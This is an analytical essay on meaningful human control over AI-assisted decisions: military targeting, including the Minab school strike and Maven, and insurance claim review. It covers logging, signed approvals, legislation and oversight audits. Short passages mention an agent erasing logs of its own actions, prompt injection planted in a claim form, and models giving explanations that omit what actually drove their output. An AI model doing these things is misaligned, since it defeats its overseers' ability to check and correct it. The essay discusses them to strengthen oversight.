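Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, object to the word "control" because they think it suggests micromanaging machines that have little autonomy. They propose modelling the relationship between humans and machines on mission command, in which a commander explains an operation's purpose and desired result, sets the acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to decide how to proceed. Many Western armies say they work this way. The commander's four tasks are to establish the intent, assign roles, set rules and constraints, and monitor progress.

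This resembles a standing permission with clear limits, which has the advantage of relying on something commanders already know how to do. It also establishes where to make decisions that the label "human in the loop" tends to obscure, such as how much risk to civilians is acceptable in an operation.

However, mission command depends on trust and shared understanding. A lieutenant who understands the purpose of an attack on a supply depot will stop if the depot turns out to be full of refugees, without needing a rule about refugees. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. Where a machine can't recognise that an order no longer serves its purpose, the commander has to foresee the problem and write a constraint for it, which brings back much of the detailed control that the proposal was meant to avoid.

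### Could faster targeting protect civilians?

Some people argue that better information would reduce harm to civilians. Admiral Cooper of US Central Command said in March that AI tools help leaders "cut through the noise and make smarter decisions". A Lawfare article takes a more guarded view: the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm but lacks the institutional commitment. The article also warns that AI can magnify old sources of error as well as create new ones, because it lets each operator engage more targets.

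Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". Software that copies the existing process would make the same errors faster. Lewis thinks AI tools could include features to protect civilians, but says militaries rarely ask for them.

The benefit of faster targeting depends on whether an army uses the speed to strike more targets or to strike the same targets sooner. Suppose new software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, and the army then strikes ten times as many targets. The number of mistaken strikes rises fivefold. But if the army would have struck all those targets anyway, just more slowly, the number falls by half. Defenders of the technology tend to have the second case in mind, and critics the first. The Iran campaign may have had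 elements of both, since planners had prepared many targets in advance and the military kept finding more.

### Responsibility gaps and crumple zones

Loss of control matters partly because people usually blame someone for a result only if that person could have known about it and prevented it. In a 2004 article on the "responsibility gap", the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this condition is not met when machines learn from experience. He reasoned that neither the maker nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do, so it would be unjust to blame either, and nobody can be held responsible.

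Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He held that a just war requires someone who can fairly take responsibility for the deaths. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrongly, the commander doesn't control its choice, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

A decision-support system appears to close the responsibility gap, because a person approves the strike. Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone" (2019) suggests that this person may be the wrong one to blame. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the nearest human operator in a highly automated system may absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, even if that operator had little control. Elish's examples include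 the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447. The idea also seems to fit the tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand after a Patriot missile hit a US Navy jet.

The usual reply to both worries is that commanders and designers remain answerable for putting the system into use. Amoroso and colleagues make this case about Lavender. If an army knows that the software is wrong about 10% or so of the people it marks, and attacks based on its recommendations, it accepts the virtual certainty of attacking people it may not lawfully attack, even though it can't predict which recommendations will be wrong. In their view, the state is then responsible, and individuals may be criminally responsible too.

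This answers much of Matthias's argument, since makers and operators can often foresee a rate of error even if they can't foresee a particular error. Matthias could respond that this answer makes the commander responsible for running a risk, which is less than being responsible for killing a particular person. That is true, but the law already treats many deaths this way, including deaths caused by employers who ignore known dangers. This answer is weaker when nobody has measured the error rate, although a commander can also be held responsible for deploying a system without measuring it.

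The debate also tends to conflate blame with the duty to answer for a decision. Blame requires fault, but the duty to answer belongs to whoever had the right to decide, and it includes explaining what happened even if nobody was at fault. A responsibility gap, if there is one, removes the blame but not this duty.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. A US military investigation preliminarily found that the US had carried out the attack, according to two officials quoted in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had still not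 directly accepted the blame.

The problem with the data is fairly well established. The school building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to an analysis of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer, it had separate entrances by early 2016, and Google Earth showed an outdoor play area by 2017. US Central Command officers nevertheless used outdated data to create the target coordinates, according to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch (2026).

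The Decoder cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst flagged the change in 2019, but the note went unseen and the relevant computer systems were not connected. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that databases carried warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. According to two unnamed sources, senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

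These two reports are compatible. The analyst's note was about this site, whereas the warnings Cohen describes seem to have been about the age of the intelligence. An officer could have seen that a record was old without learning that the site was now a school. If many records on the list carried the same warning, it would also have done little to single out this one. But an old record is a reason to obtain a new photograph, which in this case would probably have been enough to reveal the school.

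The role of the software is much less clear. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to common human error in wartime. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached a similar conclusion from its own sources. The New York Times also reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. But according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. O'Connor also mentions media reports of "an over-reliance on AI".

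Both versions could be true. Maven might have recommended a site that the military's records already listed as a naval facility. The software would then have repeated a human error and perhaps given the site a higher priority. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether a vision model examined recent images of the site, or whether the screen showed how old the record was.

There is no public account of who approved the target, how long that person had to decide, or whether they saw a warning. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, which is likely but is only his opinion. Semafor reported that it was unclear whether anyone had requested a detailed comparison of old and new satellite images, and that without one, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. That is hard to reconcile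 with Cohen's report unless the reviewers and the commanders who bypassed the warnings were different people.

### The standards applied to Minab

The table assumes that the reports about outdated records and bypassed warnings are correct.

| Standard | What it asks about the strike | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Did a person authorise it? | Very probably |
| Tracking | Did the whole system respond to the reasons and facts that mattered? | No, because the US had every reason to spare a school and a school had stood there for years |
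| Tracing | Does it lead back to someone who understood the system and its likely effects? | Probably, if senior commanders knew that the data was old |
| Extended control for decision support | Could the approving officer judge the recommendation and its likely effects? | Unknown, because it is unclear what that officer saw |
| Meaningful human command | Did commanders set an intent and suitable limits, and monitor the results? | The intent was to hit a naval base, but commanders set no limit on the age of data or did not enforce one |

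The case fits neither argument about control well. A person very probably authorised the strike and it still destroyed a school, so authorisation did not provide the control that matters. But the loss of control doesn't seem to have come mainly from a machine outpacing its reviewers. The record had been wrong for about ten years, which left plenty of time to correct it. Speed mattered only at the end, when commanders reportedly decided not to wait for newer intelligence.

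Minab also gives some support to the case for better software. A program that compared each target with recent images and marked any site with new walls or a playground might well have caught the error. The objection is that the military already had warnings and commanders went ahead anyway. But a more specific warning would have been harder to ignore, and software could also have blocked the strike until someone supplied a recent image. A moratorium on AI would not have corrected the record. It might have slowed the campaign enough for someone to check the record, though the same commanders would still have been in a hurry.

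If Cohen's sources are right, there is no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, because people knew that the intelligence was old, could foresee that some of it would be wrong, and could have waited. Responsibility is hard to assign because there are too many candidates, including whoever maintained the database, the people who left the systems unconnected, the commanders who bypassed the warnings, and the officer who gave the final approval. A US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

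The final approver is the obvious person to end up in the crumple zone, but blaming that officer alone would be unfair if the screen showed a naval base and gave no warning. Software can also take the blame for other people's decisions. Blaming the AI would protect the commanders who chose speed, while blaming "human error" could protect the institution and its suppliers if the term came to mean one careless analyst.

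The law doesn't require a choice between these explanations. Just Security explains that the naval base was a lawful target but the school, once it was in civilian use and physically separate, was not. It treats individual criminal responsibility as a separate question. An honest mistake about a building may be a defence for the person who made it, but the attack can still be unlawful if the attackers failed to take feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch thinks they clearly failed to do so and that the findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". According to EconoTimes, a UN mission went further and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

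The duty to answer has most plainly gone unmet. The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. According to Cohen, the first two were complete within a week and indicated that the US was responsible. The third, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it. A US official said that an independent investigation was meant to replace it. That investigation reported to Central Command in April. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to hold the report back until after the midterm elections. By 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote, the Pentagon had not released the findings.

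Cohen's sources also said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. Lewis told O'Connor that the risk depends less on whether a human or a machine makes the decision than on whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. If the sources are right, investigators did check, but most of the people who could have used their findings did not see them.

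## Marking and logging the boundary

Marking, logging and attribution could each have helped US Central Command find out whether AI contributed to the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Marking shows people which content a model produced, so an analyst can tell that software drew a box on an image. Logging records what happened, so staff can later look up which model drew the box and when. Attribution ties an act to a person, such as the officer who accepted the box as a target. A system can have one without the others. For example, an insurer might log every model output but lack attribution because six reviewers share an account.

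### Labels that survive copying

The simplest mark is a visible label, such as a coloured border around text that a model wrote. It works as long as the text stays on that screen. If a reviewer copies two sentences into an email, the border is not copied with them, and a colleague who reads the email will probably take them for the reviewer's own finding.

A more durable method is to store content with provenance data, a record of where it came from. For the insurer's summary, this might include the model and its version, the prompt, the source documents and the time. The orchestration layer passes this data along with the text, and each program that handles the text keeps the data, adds a record of any changes it makes, and uses the data to display a label. C2PA, an industry standard best known for images and video, attaches provenance data to a file with a digital signature, so that software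 can check whether the file has changed since.

Screenshots, printouts and copied text usually lose provenance data. The insurer can partly make up for this by storing a hash, a short number calculated from the text, for every passage its models write. Anyone who finds an unlabelled passage can calculate its hash and look for a match, but won't find one if even a comma has changed. A statistical watermark, which is a detectable pattern in a model's choice of words, survives small edits, but it is hard to detect in a few sentences and often disappears when someone paraphrases or translates the text.

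If a reviewer corrects one date in a model's summary, neither "written by a model" nor "written by a person" is accurate, so the software needs a label for edited text. Labeling where an idea came from is much harder. If the reviewer reads in the summary that an injury predates the policy, then writes the same thing in a note in their own words, the note is human text that may contain the model's mistake. An appeals officer might then treat the summary and the note as two independent sources that agree. Intelligence staff face the same problem when several reports repeat one original source. Software can help by recording what a note's author had open while writing it.

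Labels are useful only if some of the content lacks them. If models wrote nearly everything on the reviewer's screen, it would be better to label the few documents that came from the claimant or a doctor.

### Event logs

An event log is a list of entries that software adds to each time something happens. To reconstruct what a model contributed to a case, staff need at least the model's version, its input, its output and the time. They also need the versions of the prompt, the threshold and the routing rules, because changing any of these can change the outcome for the same file.

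The log has to contain the model's output as well as its input, because running the model again may not reproduce the output. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run may produce a different summary, and the supplier may have withdrawn the old version. For the input, the insurer needs a copy of the claimant's file as it was when the model ran, or a hash of each document and a rule against deleting the originals. A link to the file is not enough, because someone may add a document the following week.

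A claim passes through several programs, each with its own log, so the logs need a shared case number. The programs' clocks may also differ. If the clock on the reviewer's computer is three seconds slow, the combined log could show the approval arriving before the summary it was based on. Numbering the steps avoids this problem.

The log should also include a short entry for each of the 9,448 claims a month that the insurer pays without human review. If each entry recorded the score, the threshold and the model version, someone could later work out which claims a different threshold would have flagged.

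### Signed approvals

Ordinary logs usually attribute an act to an account, but a whole team may use the account, or someone may have left it logged in. A signed approval gives stronger evidence. The reviewer has a private key, a secret number that a card or phone can store, and software uses it to produce a signature for particular content. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If *m* is the content and H is the function that calculates its hash, then

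*s* = Sign(private key, H(*m*)),

and the check Verify(public key, H(*m*), *s*) succeeds only if that private key signed that content.

If *m* includes only "refuse claim 4471", the reviewer's signature is compatible with any summary and any set of documents. If *m* also includes hashes of the summary, the documents and the screen layout, nobody at the insurer can later substitute a better summary and pretend the reviewer approved it.

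A valid cryptographic signature is evidence that somebody used the key, but not that they read what they signed. A Cigna doctor who signed off a batch of refusals unread could have done so with a valid signature. At the least, the log should record one signature on 50 refusals as a single act instead of 50 approvals.

Attribution also has to cover people who acted before the case arrived. The manager who sets the threshold and the developer who writes the prompt can also sign those choices. When an agent acts, its log entry should include the standing permission it used and the person who granted it. Authenticated delegation lets outside organisations check that permission and who granted it.

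The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act Text* (2026), a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, applies attribution to military AI. It would require the Pentagon to identify a legally accountable commander for each "engagement or class of engagements", however much AI contributed to choosing the target. Someone would then be accountable for every strike, but if a class covered all strikes in a week, it would be hard to tell from the commander's name who decided on any one of them.

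### How chained hashes reveal a changed entry

A tamper-evident log lets people detect any later change to it. The usual method is to calculate each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash together. If *e*ᵢ is the entry and *h*ᵢ its hash, then

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ),

where ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. Changing one entry therefore changes its own hash and every hash after it.

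In a toy version of this, each entry is a number and the starting hash is 11. The system computes each new hash by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the entry and keeping the last two digits. Suppose the second entry is the 20 seconds a reviewer spent on a claim, and a manager later changes it to 90.

| Entry number | Original entry | Original hash | Altered entry | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
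| 1 | 48 | 25 | 48 | 25 |
| 2 | 20 | 95 | 90 | 65 |
| 3 | 65 | 30 | 65 | 20 |

If the manager changes the entry but leaves the stored hash of 95, anyone who repeats the sum will get 65 and notice the mismatch. If the manager also changes that hash, the next hash will no longer match. The manager could recalculate the whole chain, but anyone who had written down the final hash of 30 would see that it had changed to 20.

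A second false entry could easily defeat this toy example by bringing the final hash back to 30. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. There is no publicly known practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

The protection works only if someone outside the insurer holds a recent hash, because an administrator who controls the log and all the copies of the hashes can rewrite both. The insurer could send the latest hash to an outside auditor every evening. The administrator could then alter entries undetected only until the next hash was sent. Sending it hourly would shorten that window from a day to an hour.

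A related structure, the Merkle tree, combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until only one hash is left. If the insurer has 10,000 records, a claimant can confirm that their own record is in the tree using only 14 of its hashes, without seeing anyone else's record.

Reviewers can't use hashes to detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it, or an event that never reached the log. For example, if a timer starts when the file downloads in the background, the hash chain will preserve the wrong reading.

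### A decision record for one refused claim

A decision record stores what the software produced, what the person saw and what the person did. Suppose claim 4471 is for £1,840 of treatment to the claimant's right shoulder. The scoring model flags it because of an old medical note about a shoulder injury from before the policy began. The nine documents in the file include a letter in which a surgeon explains that the old injury was to the left shoulder. The summary leaves this letter out, and a reviewer approves the refusal.

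| Field | Entry for claim 4471 | Question it answers | Do ordinary logs have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Claim 4471; opened 10:02:10, approved 10:06:00 | Which claim was this, and when did the review happen? | Yes |
| Versions | Scoring model 3.2; summarising model 1.8 | Which software produced the output? | Sometimes |
| Settings | Threshold of 0.80, set by the head of claims; prompt 12, written by a named developer | What had people settled beforehand? | Rarely |
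| Input | Hashes of all nine documents | What did the models have to work with? | In part |
| Output | Score of 0.86; proposed refusal; 140-word summary | What did the software propose? | Usually |
| On the screen | The proposal, the summary and links to three documents | What could the reviewer see at once? | Rarely |
| Withheld | The score; six documents, including the surgeon's letter, behind a "show all" link | What did the reviewer not see, or have to look for? | Almost never |
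| Documents opened | The claim form and the old medical note | Which evidence did the reviewer consult? | Sometimes |
| Time spent | File open for 3 min 50 s; reviewer active for 1 min 35 s | Was there time to check? | Open time only |
| Options offered | Refuse (one click) or pay (written reasons required); no way to ask for more evidence | What else could the reviewer have done? | Almost never |
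| Choice | Refuse | What did the reviewer do? | Yes |
| Reason given | "Injury predates policy", filled in by the model and not edited | Why did the insurer refuse, and whose words are these? | The text, but not its origin |
| Person and authority | Reviewer 27, personal signature; may refuse claims up to £5,000 | Who answers for the refusal, and did they have the right to make it? | Account name only |
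| Effect | Refusal sent at 10:06:02 | What happened as a result? | Yes |

An ordinary log might record only that reviewer 27 approved the refusal at 10:06. Anyone who later found the surgeon's letter would conclude that the reviewer had missed it. With the full record, an investigator can see that the summary left the letter out and that the screen hid it behind a link. The reviewer may still deserve criticism for not looking further, but so may whoever designed the screen. If the letter had been at the top of the screen, the same fields would be evidence against the reviewer.

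The field for withheld information is the hardest to complete. Software can list everything in the claim file that the screen didn't show, but it can't list a document that the hospital never sent. The field therefore needs a stated limit, such as the contents of the claim file. Some information may be withheld for a good reason. In this example, the insurer hides the score so that a high number doesn't sway the reviewer. If the log didn't record that the score was hidden, an investigator might wrongly assume that the reviewer had relied on it.

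The record has both open time and active time because a file can be open while the reviewer is doing something else. Active time is also imperfect. It usually counts scrolling, typing and mouse movements, so someone reading carefully without touching the mouse looks idle.

A similar record for a strike would include the images on the officer's screen, the age of each source, any warnings, the weapon options and their order, and whether the officer approved one target or a list. In the Minab case, it would help establish whether the officer who approved the target had seen a warning that the intelligence was old.

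### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

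Article 19 requires suppliers to keep the automatic logs under their control, and Article 26 places the same duty on organisations that use the systems. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. If the insurer held the approvals and its supplier held the model's inputs, an investigator would need both sets of logs to reconstruct a refusal. Article 26 also requires the organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't expressly require a record of what those people saw.

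The duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The insurer's claims model may not be on the list. The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it would not require a European army to keep logs of a platform like Maven.

Article 50 requires suppliers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, with exceptions such as standard editing tools. The insurer's summaries might need such a mark, but a risk score alone probably wouldn't.

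### The US defence bills

Congress sets policy for the US armed forces each year in a National Defense Authorization Act. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Pentagon a year to update its policies on military AI, including Directive 3000.09. The section covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about using force. These include systems for target development and for matching weapons to targets, so the section would cover Maven. Bryan Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that extending the directive to mission planning would be a "big change".

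Section 1513 covers even systems that merely support decisions, whereas the EU's AI Act exempts some that don't materially influence them. Under section 1513, then, nobody would have to prove that a system influenced a decision. But the House wording depends on what a system is intended for, so it might miss a general-purpose chatbot that a planner happened to consult.

Section 1513 requires the new policies to include "appropriate requirements for auditability, traceability, and accountability", but leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate. The Pentagon would report to Congress twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems it had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. The reports would cover whole systems rather than individual strikes. Section 1512 would create a registry of version histories for AI on platforms that serve several parts of the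 Pentagon. Investigators could use the registry to find out which versions were available on a given day, but they would still need a log of the case to learn which version had produced a particular recommendation.

The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Kelly introduced as S. 4682 on 4 June, is more specific. Systems would have to keep records of "relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions", in enough detail for a review after an attack. Most of the bill concerns autonomous weapons, but this requirement also applies to any "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops, acquires or operates, so it appears to cover software that only recommends targets. The requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", which gives the Pentagon considerable discretion.

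Kelly's bill would also set up a central repository of incidents, including cases in which AI selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if no attack followed. Recording these cases is valuable because records of strikes alone leave out the bad recommendations that people rejected. Operators could report concerns about a system's reliability or its screens without fear of reprisal.

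O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the Senate Armed Services Committee put parts of Kelly's proposal into its version of the defence bill in June. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the committee's text largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed but includes substantial portions of Kelly's. It would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic, and would create an incident repository. Liang's summary doesn't mention records of what operators did, perhaps only for brevity. If the committee left them out, the text would lose the part of Kelly's requirement that is most useful for locating the human decision.

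The table compares the provisions with four things an investigator would want from a decision record.

| Provision | Model version | What the person saw | What the person did | Who the person was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most high-risk systems | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, for those who verified the result |
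| House sections 1512 and 1513 | Version history for shared platforms | Left to the Pentagon | Left to the Pentagon | Left to the Pentagon |
| Kelly's S. 4682 | Perhaps, as part of "decision logic" | Perhaps, as part of target selection data | Yes | Not expressly |

None of these provisions clearly requires a record of what was on the screen. S. 4682 comes closest, since a review of an operator's actions would make little sense without such a record.

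### The negotiated text of December 2026

The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate committee had approved its version 18 to 9, but a vote to open debate in the full Senate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to put robust limits on military AI into the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

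On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that draws on its own bill and the House-passed bill. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate released versions that day that still differed.

It is unconfirmed whether section 1513 or the Senate's record-keeping requirement survived the negotiations, and the Senate committee's announcement lists no individual provisions. The negotiators kept several other proposals from the same House draft, but at least one now has a weaker heading. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the heading of a section on research budgets has changed from "review and certification" to "review and guidance". A similar change to the AI provisions could turn a duty to keep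 records into a request for a report. For now, both provisions are best treated as proposals.

### Cost and secrecy

Storage is cheap for a system like the insurer's. If a full record takes 200 kilobytes and the short entry for an unflagged claim takes 2, a month's records come to about 130 megabytes. Staff time costs more. If reviewers spent an extra 30 seconds writing a reason for each of the 552 flagged claims, that would take up 4.6 of their 40 hours, so the software should fill in every field it can measure. The largest cost is probably building the system, especially if the models, the database and the screens come from different suppliers.

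Military records would be larger because they include images and video. An army could save space by storing only the frames that appeared on the officer's screen, but investigators then could not look for what the vision model had missed. Keeping the original video of approved and rejected targets for some months would be a reasonable compromise. Logging need not delay urgent decisions, because software can do it in the background and a unit without a network connection can upload its log later.

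Secrecy is a good reason to restrict who can read a log, but not to go without one. It doesn't explain why Central Command's own staff apparently had no record of AI's role to consult. Kelly's bill would keep the incident repository under the usual classification rules and give Congress closed briefings. An army could also give an outside body a hash of each day's log without disclosing the contents. Years later, an inspector with the right clearance could use the hash to check that nobody had changed the log. The army would be wise to add a secret random number before calculating the hash, since an outsider might otherwise guess a short entry and test the guess against the hash.

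However, restricted logs do little for public accountability. A perfect record of the Minab strike would not help the families if the Pentagon never released it.

### Staff privacy and attackers

A log that shows twenty-second approvals also lets managers time reviewers. They might use it to demand faster work, which would make the reviews worse, or to discipline a reviewer who overturns too many refusals. Reviewers who expect this could start leaving files open while they do something else. The insurer could let managers see team averages and require a complaint or a formal investigation before anyone links a record to a reviewer's name. This protection is incomplete because somebody must still be able to make that link if decisions are to be attributed. Having someone outside the line of management hold the list of names would help.

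The logs also contain claimants' medical details, which data-protection law may require the insurer to delete. Deleting them from the chain would break it, so the insurer can put only hashes there and store the details elsewhere. It can then delete the details, along with any random numbers it added to them, and leave the chain intact. Nobody can reconstruct the decision after that, so the insurer should set the deletion date after the deadline for appeals.

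A complete set of decision records would attract thieves because it brings together information that would otherwise be scattered across many systems. An enemy who read Maven's logs might learn which sensors had found a target and which sites the US had overlooked. Encryption and short retention periods reduce the damage. Spreading the records across several stores can also help, though it makes them slower to search.

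An attacker might alter the log to hide an intrusion. Chained hashes can reveal the alteration but not restore the original, so the insurer also needs a separate copy. The programs that handle claims should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. This matters especially for agents, since an agent with permission to tidy up files could erase the record of its own actions, deliberately or by accident. If staff use a language model to search the logs, an attacker could also plant instructions for that model in a claim form.

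### Stated reasons and real ones

The reason a language model gives for its recommendation may not be the real one. Researchers have found models relying on a hint planted in a question and then leaving it out of their explanations. Storing such explanations in a record could mislead readers, who may take them as evidence of how the software worked.

This affects how the Pentagon would interpret "decision logic" in Kelly's bill. The logic of a fixed rule is the rule, but for a neural network the term might mean billions of numerical weights that nobody can interpret, or a paragraph of explanation generated by the model. A more useful interpretation would cover what people can check, including the model version, the inputs, the threshold, the routing rules and the order in which the software listed the options. The record could still contain the model's explanation if it had a label such as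 "model's stated reason".

The reason field is useful even when a person or model doesn't record the real reason for a decision, because a stated reason gives the claimant something specific to dispute. A reviewer who refused claim 4471 because the queue was long would be unlikely to write that down, but the claimant can still use the surgeon's letter to disprove the stated reason, "Injury predates policy".

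To find out what influenced the model, the insurer could score claim 4471 again without the old medical note and see whether the result falls below 0.80. It can do this only if it has kept all nine documents and still has access to version 3.2 of the scoring model, so its contract with the supplier should guarantee that access for as long as claimants can appeal.

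## Auditing whether people really decided

A decision record can more easily show that a reviewer didn't exercise judgement than that they did. If a reviewer approved a refusal two seconds after opening a forty-page file, they clearly didn't read it. If they opened every document and took ten minutes, an auditor still can't tell whether they understood the documents or would have approved the refusal anyway. Asking the reviewer may not help much, because people can be confident in inadequate checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran plenty of generic checks, which a log would have recorded, but didn't look for evidence that would have exposed the problem.

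Auditors can read a sample of records or replay old cases without involving the original reviewers. To find out whether the reviewers' judgement makes a difference, auditors usually have to give them test cases and either vary the software's recommendations or plant errors in them.

### Reading a sample of records

The auditor draws claims at random and asks an experienced assessor to decide each one from the full file, without showing them the model's proposal, the reviewer's choice or any later complaint. The auditor then compares the assessor's decisions with the reviewers' to estimate how many approvals were wrong, and uses the records to help explain why.

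An audit should include cases in which the reviewer agreed with the software, not only those in which the reviewer overruled it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of these agreements to look for rubber-stamping. The sample also needs claims that no reviewer saw, because oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers (*Beyond accuracy*, 2026).

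The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests sampling decision logs at a set rate, such as 10%. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a self-assessment tool, not a test of legal compliance. For the insurer, 10% of all claims would be 1,000 a month. Reading them at 4.3 minutes each would take about 72 hours, while the reviewers themselves have only 40. Reading a tenth of the 552 flagged claims would take four hours. A fixed percentage is also a poor guide to sample size, because the precision of an estimate depends mainly on how many records the auditor reads and hardly at all on their share of the total.

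The method works only if the assessor knows the right answer. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, note that fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy together. Using two assessors and publishing how often they disagree would at least show how much the answers depend on who gives them. When the model is accurate, a sample also reveals little about reviewers, because even someone who approves everything will have few wrong approvals.

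Sampling suits military operations because it doesn't change what officers see, but the volume of targets is a problem. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a statement by Project Maven that the program has accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. Reviewing a 10% sample of that day, at half an hour per target, would take 250 hours. Assessors also need to know what was actually at the target, and they now have fewer ways to find out. The Intercept (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon's inspector general had noted that the military had stopped funding a database that tracks civilian harm. In July, The Intercept (2026) reported that Central Command's ten-person team for reducing civilian harm was down to one.

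### Replaying a case

In a replay, the auditor runs the stored inputs through the same model version, with the same prompt and settings, and compares the result with the record. A scoring model should normally give the same score, so a mismatch suggests that the log is wrong or that something changed without being logged. A language model may write a different summary each time, but the auditor can run it repeatedly. If the summary of claim 4471 omitted the surgeon's letter in 12 of 100 runs, the omission would be a recurring fault that the insurer could have found by testing.

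This requires a model version that stays fixed. *Beyond accuracy* reports repeat runs made five months after the first. The model's name didn't specify a fixed version, so the study could not separate the possible causes of the differences between the two sets of runs.

The auditor can rerun the software but can't retest the reviewer, who would remember the claim. Instead, the auditor can show the original screen to other reviewers, mixed in with ordinary cases. If eight out of ten also approve the wrong refusal, the screen or the training is probably more to blame than the first reviewer. The same test could be valuable after a disaster. Investigators of the Minab strike could show other qualified officers what the approving officer saw, if the military kept it, and count how many would not have approved the strike.

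### Varying the recommendation

An auditor can measure the recommendation's influence by giving reviewers the same kinds of file with different proposals on the screen. The influence is

P(refuse | screen proposes refusal) − P(refuse | screen proposes payment).

Suppose the auditor takes 200 closed claims that the insurer should have paid and mixes them with others so they don't stand out. The auditor attaches a proposed refusal to a random half of the 200 and a proposed payment to the rest. If reviewers refuse 45 of the 100 claims with a proposed refusal and 5 of the 100 with a proposed payment, then proposing refusal instead of payment raises wrongful refusals by 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 29 to 51. The auditor should repeat the test with claims the insurer should refuse. Some influence on those claims is welcome if the model is good, so a single figure for all claims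 would be hard to interpret.

A milder version of the test removes the recommendation instead of reversing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), who gave people a pretrial case file with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score made their decisions no more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions. A tool's influence may also change over time, so a test in the first month might not show how much it affects decisions in the second year. The same work cites Stevenson (2018), who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits.

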